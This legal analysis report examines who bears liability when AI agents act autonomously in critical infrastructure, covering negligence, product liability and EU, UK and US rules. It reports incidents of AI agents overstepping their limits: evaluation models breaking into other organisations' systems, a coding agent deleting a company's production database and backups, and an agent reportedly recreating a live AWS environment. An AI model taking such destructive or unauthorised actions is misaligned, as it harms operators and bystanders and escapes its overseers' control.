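# Liability and regulatory accountability for autonomous AI actions in critical infrastructure

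## AI agents in critical infrastructure and the firms behind them

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as electricity, water, payments, transport and cloud computing, though the exact list varies between statutes. Firms that run these systems have begun to hand some decisions to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. If an agent cuts off a town's power by mistake, somebody has to bear the loss, and a public authority will want to know which firm let it happen. Legislatures wrote most of the relevant law with people and simpler machines in mind. That law is spread across negligence, product liability, contracts between firms, the EU's AI Act and sector-specific rules. As of December 2026, the EU, the UK and the US differ on who bears the loss and which firm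 is held responsible.

### How an agent differs from older automation

Machines have acted on power grids without human approval for generations. A protection relay measures the current or voltage on a line and, when the reading crosses a limit that an engineer has set, trips a circuit breaker (a switch that interrupts the current) in a fraction of a second. The same reading produces the same result every time, and an investigator can later compare the reading with the setting to check whether the relay worked correctly. Trading algorithms are more complicated, and some contain statistical models that surprise even their developers. But usually a programmer wrote the rule for when to buy or sell, and the program can do little except place and cancel orders.

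An agent is given a goal and a set of tools, and it works out the steps itself. Its goal might be to restore supply to as many homes as possible, and its tools might let it read the network diagram, query sensors and operate switches. If the agent runs on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), it may act differently in the same situation, because engineers usually build some randomness into such models, as CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) explains. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote that guidance with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. The agencies treat fixed-logic control programs separately from machine learning and agents because they consider the safety and security problems of learning systems harder.

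With AI agents, investigators no longer have a rule, written in advance, to check an action against. Earlier automated systems also acted quickly and without a human, but they followed such rules. The change matters a good deal for liability because much of the law depends on finding the point at which a person or firm made a bad choice.

### What agents may do in grids, banks and the cloud

The best-documented AI agents in live use on the US grid read information and advise staff. The California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid, uses them to review outage requests, the notices that power plants and line owners file before taking equipment out of service. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports from a 2026 industry panel that the agents process more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and that human reviewers keep final authority. Khuhro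 is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, so the figures deserve some caution. The claim about final authority does too, because a reviewer who arrives each morning to 500 finished analyses may not look hard at many of them. CISA's guidance lists this kind of overreliance among the risks. The project did move slowly, however, with a pilot that Latitude Media says began with months of listening sessions with more than 200 of the ISO's grid operators.

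Grid companies in China have gone further. On 30 July 2025, a few hours after a typhoon made landfall, a dispatcher in the city of Jiaxing dealt with a tripped line with help from an AI "virtual chief dispatcher", according to China Daily (2025). That system is in use, but a person makes the decisions. In a pilot in nearby Xinchang County on 12 June 2026, a dispatch agent issued the commands that halted hydropower units and changed how five power lines were running, to absorb a surge of solar power. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) mentions no human approval step, and adds that the company plans to extend the system within the province. State media would be unlikely to report any failures at a state company. The Xinchang agent learned by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, which shows that an agent need not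 be a chatbot connected to equipment.

Elsewhere the work is at an earlier stage. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Argonne National Laboratory has built a research "co-pilot" for control rooms called GridMind. Utilities generally use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. In December 2025, CISA described the typical plant as having predictive models close to the machinery and language models in the business network, where they work on exported data.

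In cloud computing, AI agents already routinely change live systems. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, for example, can alter the software environments that services run on. By default it asks for authorisation before each action, but users configure what it may do, according to an Amazon spokesperson in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. The customer's settings therefore determine how autonomous the agent is. Banks have the longest experience with software that handles money without human approval of each action, such as trading algorithms that place orders and fraud filters that block card payments. These are not agents in the full sense, because staff set their rules or thresholds in advance.

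### Who controls the agent and who can see what it does

One agent usually involves several firms. The developer trains the general-purpose model. The integrator builds that model into a system for a particular use and sells it. The operator runs the infrastructure and deploys the agent, which one of its employees supervises. The agent's actions can also affect the operator's customers, as well as bystanders who have no contract with any of these firms, such as a driver hurt at a junction where the traffic lights have failed.

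| Party | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, its general safeguards, the timing of updates | Its own test results, and the model's traffic if it hosts the model; usually nothing of the physical network |
| Integrator | The agent's instructions, tools and built-in limits | The design of the whole system; its behaviour in service only as far as the contract gives access |
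| Operator | Whether to use the agent at all, its permissions, the data it receives, staffing | The physical network and whatever logs it keeps, but not the inside of the model |
| Supervising employee | The override, if there is time to use it | The control-room screen |
| Customer | Very little, apart from buying backup power | The loss of service |
| Bystander | Nothing | Often not even that an agent was involved |

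One company can hold several of these roles. The EU AI Act uses two different categories, "provider" and "deployer". A provider places an AI system or model on the market under its own name, and can be the developer, the integrator or the operator. The deployer is usually the operator.

Control and knowledge are split across the firms in this chain. A developer may understand its model well but not know that a given breaker feeds a hospital, while the operator knows about the hospital but cannot look inside the model. The records that might connect what the two firms know are often poor. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) judged that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. CISA notes that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce, even though regulators may require one.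 An injured customer is in a worse position, because they must build a case from records that someone else may not have kept.

### Compensating victims and answering to regulators

Civil liability is a duty to compensate the victim of a harm, who enforces it with a lawsuit. The most common ground is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Regulatory accountability is a duty owed to a public authority, which enforces it with orders, fines or bans whether or not anyone receives compensation.

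One event can lead to both liability and regulatory action. Suppose an agent at a water company adds too much chlorine and residents fall ill. The residents can sue for their injuries, and the drinking-water regulator can fine the company or order it to switch the agent off. Compensating the residents does not cancel the fine, and none of the fine goes to them. If an engineer catches the bad dose before it leaves the plant, nobody has an injury to sue over, but the regulator may still act. A company can also satisfy its regulator and still lose in court. Criminal law is separate from both, though it came up in one of the incidents of 2026.

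### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

Until recently, lawyers could discuss these questions only through hypothetical cases. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. Its models had entered Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent.

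The disclosure prompted a rival, Anthropic, to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces them to a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation firm, Irregular, about whether the test environment was sealed off from the internet. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. The company wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", a commitment about repairs, not an admission of legal liability. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026), OpenAI further disclosed in September that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in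 unexpected ways, and a review was still under way.

Unusually, the developer in these cases was running its own model, so there was no integrator selling a product and no operator using it to serve customers, and the affected organisations were bystanders. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) called responsibility an untested legal question. Stan's *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026) went further, saying the law has no clear answer. "Untested" seems more accurate, because there is plenty of law on firms whose tools damage strangers, but lawyers lack decisions applying it to agents.

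The PocketOS case looks much more like ordinary commerce. PocketOS sells software to car rental businesses. In late April 2026, a coding agent made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups. According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the deletion took nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, but cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account of itself. The case involves an almost complete chain of firms: a developer (Anthropic), an integrator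 (Cursor), an operator (PocketOS), a host whose interface accepted the command (Railway), and downstream rental firms that had no part in these decisions. Each firm in the chain could blame another with some justification. PocketOS, by its founder's account, had also not realised that a token the agent found would allow such a deletion.

The cause of a reported outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is disputed. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in parts of mainland China. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes,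 but it had the permissions of the employee using it, which were broader than expected because of a human error. Amazon rejected the employees' account, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and arguing that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It also said that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool, and The Decoder quotes one who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said the claim of a second event was entirely false.

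The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon disputes the cause in its statement but does not deny that Kiro made the change. If excessive permissions allowed an agent to take a drastic step, the damage would not have occurred without both, and a court would not have to choose between them. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer blaming the permissions.

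Of these events, only the AWS outage clearly took place inside a critical infrastructure company, and it disrupted a tool for viewing costs but not computing or storage. Car rental software is not critical infrastructure, and by most definitions neither is a repository of AI models. Anthropic did not name the organisations its models entered, and whether a government website counts depends on the service behind it. No one has reported that any of these incidents cut off an essential service. Ordinary automation has a worse record of doing so. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed a separate AWS outage on a bug in its automation software.

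### An example: the wrong breaker

No agent is known to have caused a serious failure of an essential service, so the law is easiest to explain with an invented case. An electricity distributor runs the local wires that carry power from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses. It buys an agent from an integrator, and the agent runs on a developer's model. The distributor lets the agent open and close breakers to reroute power after faults, without asking first. An employee in the control room watches and can take over. Many distributors already use fixed-rule software for such rerouting, and an agent has reconfigured local lines in the Xinchang pilot, so the example goes only slightly beyond current practice.

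A fault occurs and the agent opens the wrong breaker. Sixty thousand customers lose power for five hours, and the losses come to €11.8m.

| Loss | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to one resident | €0.3m | 3% |
| Household appliances damaged by a surge | €0.5m | 4% |
| The distributor's own equipment | €2.0m | 17% |
| Lost business | €9.0m | 76% |
| Total | €11.8m | 100% |

The injury is the smallest loss, though most people would think of it first. About three-quarters of the total is pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. For example, a bakery that could not open its till lost a day's trade, but its property was not damaged.

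The facts do not establish why the agent picked that breaker. The distributor may have supplied an out-of-date network diagram, the integrator's software may have mislabelled a switch, or the model may have drawn a bad inference from correct information. The outage and the €11.8m are the same in each case, but the firm with the most to explain is different.

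## Negligence: what care is owed when an agent acts

A resident injured in the wrong-breaker outage has no contract with the integrator or the developer, so a claim against either would normally be in negligence. The resident would have to prove that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable firm would, that the breach caused the injury, and that an injury of that kind was foreseeable. All four elements concern the conduct of people and companies, so the agent's behaviour matters only as evidence of what they did or failed to do, perhaps months before the fault.

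The most detailed account of how these tests apply to AI comes from England. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on harm that nobody intended. It mainly concludes that English law can generally deal with such harm without a new liability regime for AI, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, though several law firms expect judges to take it seriously. Its conclusion warrants some caution. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who sat in the expert group that supported the drafting, describes the taskforce's job as promoting the use of English law. Also, very few AI cases had reached the courts when the taskforce wrote.

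US states apply much the same four tests. Each EU member state has its own law of fault, and the EU has dropped a proposed directive on AI liability.

### Which firms owe a duty

A duty of care is easiest to establish for the operator. The taskforce treats AI as a tool of whoever controls it, so a radiologist owes a patient the same duty whether or not software helps to read the scan. A distributor that must take care not to injure people by its switching therefore has the same duty when an agent does the switching. But English law usually requires a special relationship before anyone owes a duty to prevent purely financial harm, such as lost trade.

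A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises the taskforce's test for integrators: the developer of a narrowly targeted application may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, to be hard for the human user to detect, and to cause harm. An agent built to operate breakers fits that description fairly well, because the integrator knows what the product is for and the employee watching it may have only seconds to notice a mistake.

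An integrator that sends out updates to fix risks is also more likely to have taken on a duty. A&O Shearman's lawyers found this surprising, since it seems to penalise firms for making their products safer. They think the fear of liability for not updating will probably outweigh the incentive to withhold updates, which seems right for a product that controls live electrical equipment.

Developers of general-purpose models are in a stronger position. The taskforce thinks they are unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because these models have so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen the one that caused the harm. But a developer that advertises its model to utilities, or has helped an integrator adapt it for control rooms, could hardly argue that grid switching was unforeseeable.

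A developer might also owe a duty because it created a "source of danger" by releasing a model without suitable safeguards. The taskforce considers this possible but rare, and compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who is not liable for stabbings. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage. The "source of danger" argument mainly concerns criminals who misuse a model, and nobody misused the distributor's agent.

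A&O Shearman places integrators in a "squeezed middle". They may owe a duty to people downstream but be unable to pass the cost of liability up to the developer.

### What counts as reasonable care

In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, put the idea of reasonable care into algebra. The case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Under the Hand formula, a defendant is careless if

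B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution reduces the risk without removing it, the right comparison is between its cost and the expected loss it prevents. English judges weigh the same considerations but do not usually multiply them.

Suppose that the distributor could have installed a separate check on every switching command for €150,000 a year, and that the check would have cut the yearly chance of the €11.8m outage from 5% to 2%. The expected loss would fall from €590,000 a year to €236,000. That saves €354,000 a year, more than twice the cost of the check, so a distributor that went without it was careless by Hand's test. The answer would survive quite large errors in the estimates, since the check pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability by about 1.3 percentage points.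 The harder problem is that grid agents have no long accident record, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the starting figure is 5% or 0.5%. (At 0.5%, even a perfect check would save only €59,000 a year.)

Even with the check installed, an expected loss of €236,000 a year remains. If every further precaution costs more than it saves, the distributor has taken reasonable care, and victims of the 2% event cannot recover in negligence. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk agents pose to third parties.

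Courts often look at what other firms do. A report on US tort law reposted by the blog barnoldlaw (2024) warns that AI developers who skip industry-leading practices, such as rigorous safety testing, may substantially increase their exposure to liability. An essay in Noema criticizes this approach, arguing that a developer that performs all the standard tests is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers know that the safeguards will probably fail.

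Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it does not settle what care requires. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. A court could reach the same conclusion about AI testing, though a claimant would need strong evidence that a better precaution was available and affordable.

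By similar logic, the taskforce's most discussed conclusion is that a professional could be negligent for *failing* to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists the taskforce's examples, which include a radiologist who does without an affordable and highly effective system for finding tumours, and an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud across a huge volume of transactions. By analogy, a distributor that restored power by hand while its peers' agents did so in minutes might one day have to justify the delay. Today it could reply that hardly any grid company lets an agent switch lines unsupervised.

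Breaking a safety rule can also help show negligence. In many US states, a firm that breaks a safety statute without excuse is automatically negligent if the legislature meant the statute to prevent that type of accident and protect people like the claimant. Other states, and the English courts, generally treat the breach as evidence of negligence that the firm can try to rebut. Obeying the rule helps a firm's defence but does not guarantee success, because the rule may set only a minimum standard. Courts can use professional guidance in a similar way, though it lacks the force of law.

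For professionals who use AI, the taskforce expects courts to look for proper checks on the supplier, enough understanding of the system, testing, and human oversight of its output. It considers a failure to exercise oversight likely to be negligent. This is awkward for anyone running an agent, because agents are bought to act without waiting for approval. A distributor using one would have to show that other controls, such as limits on which breakers the agent can reach, were a reasonable substitute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI* shows that the taskforce recognised this difficulty in its January 2026 draft. Courts might sometimes accept that a professional can do only so much monitoring, and at other times conclude that the professional should not have used AI at all.

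In the wrong-breaker case, each firm would have an answer to the obvious allegations.

| Firm | Carelessness a claimant could allege | The firm's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Out-of-date network diagram; no check on commands; too much authority for the agent | The integrator approved this set-up and gave no warning |
| Integrator | Mislabelled switch; too little testing on real equipment | The distributor supplied the data and chose the permissions |
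| Developer | A model prone to bad inferences; no warning about use in control rooms | It could not foresee this use, or it tested as thoroughly as its rivals |

Negligence is hardest to prove against the developer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that a system's functioning may develop through processes that are opaque even to its builders, which makes it difficult to assess whether they took reasonable care.

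### Proving which failure caused the outage

Even a careless firm is liable only for harm that its carelessness caused. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the breach. If the distributor's diagram was out of date but the agent would have chosen the same breaker with a correct diagram, the error in the diagram did not cause the outage.

Answering that requires reconstructing the agent's decision. The taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. When an agent's choices are partly random, one run would prove little, so the experts would have to simulate the same situation many times. If the agent opened the wrong breaker in 70 of 100 runs with the old diagram and in 3 of 100 with a corrected one, a judge deciding on the balance of probabilities would have good reason to conclude that the old diagram caused the error.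 But the experts would need the original inputs and the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

If a firm should have kept evidence and did not, an English judge may draw inferences against it and treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (2026) traces the draft statement's version of this rule to *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*, where the defendant had failed to keep proper records. The rule matters a great deal for grid agents because few utilities could reconstruct what an AI system did. It helps claimants less when the firm kept everything it reasonably could and the model's reasoning is still obscure.

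The taskforce points to *Fairchild v Glenhaven* for cases where proof is impossible in principle. Workers in that case had developed cancer from asbestos but could not show which employer's asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that it was enough to show that an employer had materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so in the outage it could help with the resident's €0.3m at most.

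A separate rule applies when several careless parties contributed to the harm but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce sees no reason in principle why a "material contribution" to the damage could not also be enough in an AI case. The rule would fit an outage to which a poor diagram, a vague switch label and a weak model all contributed.

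### Acts that nobody chose

A firm might accept all of this and still argue that the agent's choice was the real cause of the harm. When a criminal misuses a product, the criminal's independent decision usually breaks the chain of causation between the manufacturer and the harm. An agent's decision might seem to do the same.

The taskforce rejects that argument in most cases, considering it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable when it acts alone. Part of the reason is policy, because if the agent's choice broke the chain of causation, the victim might have no one to sue.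 The taskforce's draft predicted that courts would be slow to accept that result.

This is consistent with the protection for general-purpose developers only because both conclusions depend on whether the kind of act was foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would open this breaker on this night, but anyone who builds a switching agent can foresee that it will sometimes switch the wrong thing. The integrator and the distributor are therefore unlikely to succeed in arguing that the outage was unforeseeable. The developer has a better chance, but not as good as it was a year ago, because developers have known since the PocketOS deletion that general-purpose models can take drastic steps when their access allows it.

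The taskforce is less sure about the most autonomous systems. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce acknowledges that agents working with minimal human input, or in groups, can behave in unintended and unpredictable ways, and that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. Suppose two distributors' agents, each well tested by itself, respond to one another during a storm and black out a county. It would be hard to identify a careless decision by anyone, so residents could struggle to prove negligence despite the taskforce's general confidence in existing law.

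The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added a section to the state's Civil Code on lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers all three firms in the chain. But the text, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. A developer sued in California could still argue that it had no reason to expect its model in a control room, or that the distributor's diagram was to blame. AB 316 therefore removes one defence but does not make defendants liable if they took reasonable care, which leaves California law close to what the taskforce thinks English law already is.

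The Trump administration says existing liability law is a better safeguard than new AI rules. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, applied that view to agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him as objecting to language that treats agents like people. Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan reads as a de facto federal standard for keeping detailed logs.

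Ferguson's remarks indicate how the FTC may enforce consumer law, but they do not bind a court in a negligence case. The comparison with a tool is also weakest in the hardest cases, where an agent chooses an action nobody specified. The distributor told its agent to restore power, but nobody told it to open that breaker. Calling the agent a tool also does not settle which firm is responsible for it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that it remains unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would bear the blame.

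### Why an employer's liability does not carry over

If a human controller had opened the wrong breaker, the resident could have recovered from the distributor by showing that the controller was careless. The resident would not have had to show that management was at fault, because employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work.

The distributor cannot be vicariously liable for an agent's mistake, because vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong committed by another legal person, and English law does not recognise an AI as one. The claimant must instead find a careless decision by the company or its staff. If the supervising employee ignored an alarm for ten minutes, the distributor is vicariously liable for her carelessness, but if she had four seconds to react, she was probably not careless. A company that replaces human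 controllers with agents may therefore become harder to sue for the same mistake.

Non-delegable duties fill part of the gap, because a firm cannot discharge them by handing the work to someone else, however carefully chosen. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust is liable and must itself pursue the developer for a contribution.

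Non-delegable duties are rare. They tend to arise where one party has another in its care, as in hospitals, schools and prisons. An ordinary electricity customer is not in the local distributor's care. The distributor's own workers are better placed, because an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is non-delegable. If the agent closed a breaker and energised a line that the distributor's employees were repairing, the distributor would probably be liable to them even if the integrator had made the mistake.

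Some scholars would go further and treat the agent like an employee. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that US courts could plausibly extend employers' liability to AI agents that act on behalf of "designers or users". That phrase leaves open which firm is the employer, and in the wrong-breaker case the integrator and the distributor would each say it was the other. Courts would also need a test for when an agent had been careless. They could ask whether a competent human would have been careless in doing the same thing, but agents make some mistakes that no trained controller would make and avoid others that tired controllers often make.

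*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) separates liability for voluntary reliance on an agent from the external liability of its developer and deployer. The distinction is useful here because the distributor chose to rely on the agent and the residents did not.

Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that current law might hold nobody responsible if an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. The main US hacking law, for instance, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a system on its own. Negligence does not require intent, so it may be a more promising claim for organisations whose systems are breached this way, provided that they can show a duty and a careless decision.

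### Sharing the fault

When several firms are careless, the law needs rules for dividing the damages among them. Suppose a court puts 60% of the fault for the resident's €300,000 injury on the distributor, 30% on the integrator and 10% on the developer, and the integrator is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the resident can collect the full €300,000 from any one of the firms. The distributor would probably pay and then seek a contribution from the other two. Under proportionate liability, each firm owes only its share, so the resident collects €210,000 and loses the integrator's €90,000.

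England generally applies joint and several liability to a single, indivisible injury. US states vary, and some apply it only to a defendant whose share of the fault passes a threshold, often around half.

A claimant's own fault can also reduce or defeat the claim. In England it reduces damages but never removes them entirely. In some US states any fault by the victim bars the claim, and in others the claim is barred once the victim's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. These rules are unlikely to affect a resident who was sitting at home, but they could affect the distributor if it sues the integrator over its own €2.0m of damaged equipment. The taskforce says a commercial user's award could be reduced if the user did not follow warnings supplied with the system or did not step in when errors first emerged.

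In US trials, juries often decide these percentages, and they can blame an agent even though it cannot pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people assign that blame. The study recruited 199 US participants online as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. This produced 398 records.

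Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. In a final round, the researchers taught participants legal rules for sharing liability and showed them how their percentages would affect the payments.

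In the first round, 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks (69 of 190) blamed the AI in at least one case. The AI received blame in 25% of the records. When the AI was no longer an option, participants reassigned its share in different ways, and not always to the company behind it. Three participants had started with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One gave the AI's 15% to the company, another increased the other three shares in proportion, and the third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45% but lowered the company to 30%.

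How common this "blame leakage" was depends on where one thinks the AI's share of the blame should have gone. If the company should have absorbed all of it, blame leaked in 71 of 97 records, or 73%. It went to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. But that baseline is a moral position that many reasonable jurors would reject. If the baseline is simple proportional scaling, blame leaked in 26 of 95 records, or 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that people were shifting fault away from the company. In the final round, participants rarely moved their percentages across a legal threshold once they knew what it would cost someone, and those who did gave other reasons.

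None of the cases was about infrastructure, and the participants decided alone, without witnesses or deliberation. The result also matters less in England, where judges decide nearly all negligence claims without a jury. In the case closest to the outage, an AI system deleted a business's files, and 37% of the records put some blame on the AI. In the wrong-breaker case the victims did nothing that a juror could easily criticise, so misplaced blame would probably fall on the distributor, which deployed the agent.

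## Product liability: when the agent itself counts as defective

Product liability is a form of strict liability, meaning that a victim does not have to prove carelessness. The resident injured in the wrong-breaker outage would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The integrator could not defend itself by showing that it had tested the agent as carefully as anyone could. EU manufacturers have been strictly liable for defective products since a 1985 directive, but that directive was written with physical goods in mind, and lawyers disagreed for decades about whether it covered software.

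The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive and settles the disagreement. Article 4 lists software as a product, next to electricity and raw materials. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give AI systems as an example and include software whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. The agent is therefore a product, but the distributor's network diagram that it reads probably isn't, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product.

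Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. An integrator that builds such a model into an agent it sells is still liable for the model's defects and cannot recover the money from the model's makers under the directive.

### Which agents the directive covers, and where

The new rules apply to products that a firm places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which left products launched on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

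Agents already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, but Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later modification or update may bring an older product under the new ones. According to the recitals, a substantial modification makes a product count as new, even if it comes from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. If an integrator sold an agent in 2025 that only advised controllers, then upgraded it in 2027 to operate breakers, the upgraded agent would probably be a new product. A routine bug fix would not have that effect.

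The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 states in late summer. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress. Germany has since finished. Its Bundestag passed the act on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The same source reports that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

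The delays matter because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. In a state that is late in transposing the directive, the injured resident would have to sue under the old national statute. Judges must read that statute in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, but the wording may not allow them to treat cloud software as a product.

### Which firm counts as the manufacturer

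Liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, which can be the firm that develops a product, a firm that puts its own name on another company's product, or a firm that makes a product for its own use. According to the recitals, courts should also treat the "provider" of an AI system under the EU AI Act as a manufacturer.

In the wrong-breaker case, the integrator is the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer is the manufacturer of a component, the model. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, both are liable, even if the integrator had no way to inspect the model. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as many AI developers are, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A reseller is liable only if it fails to name a responsible EU firm, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

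The electricity distributor only uses the agent, so it is normally not a manufacturer. It becomes one if it builds its own agent, and it can become one if it substantially modifies a purchased agent without the integrator's consent before putting it into service. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. A distributor that connected a purchased advisory agent to the breakers on its own initiative would fit this description quite well, but one that only chose among permissions the integrator had planned for would not.

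### What makes an agent defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The test concerns only safety, so an agent that restores power slowly may perform poorly without being defective.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of other connected products, and safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. A warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe, so the integrator could not protect itself by writing in the manual that the agent may sometimes open the wrong breaker.

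Article 7 also lists a product's ability to keep learning after sale among the factors for judging whether it is defective. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. For AI agents, this is probably the biggest difference from negligence, where the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce made an exception for acts of an unforeseeable kind.

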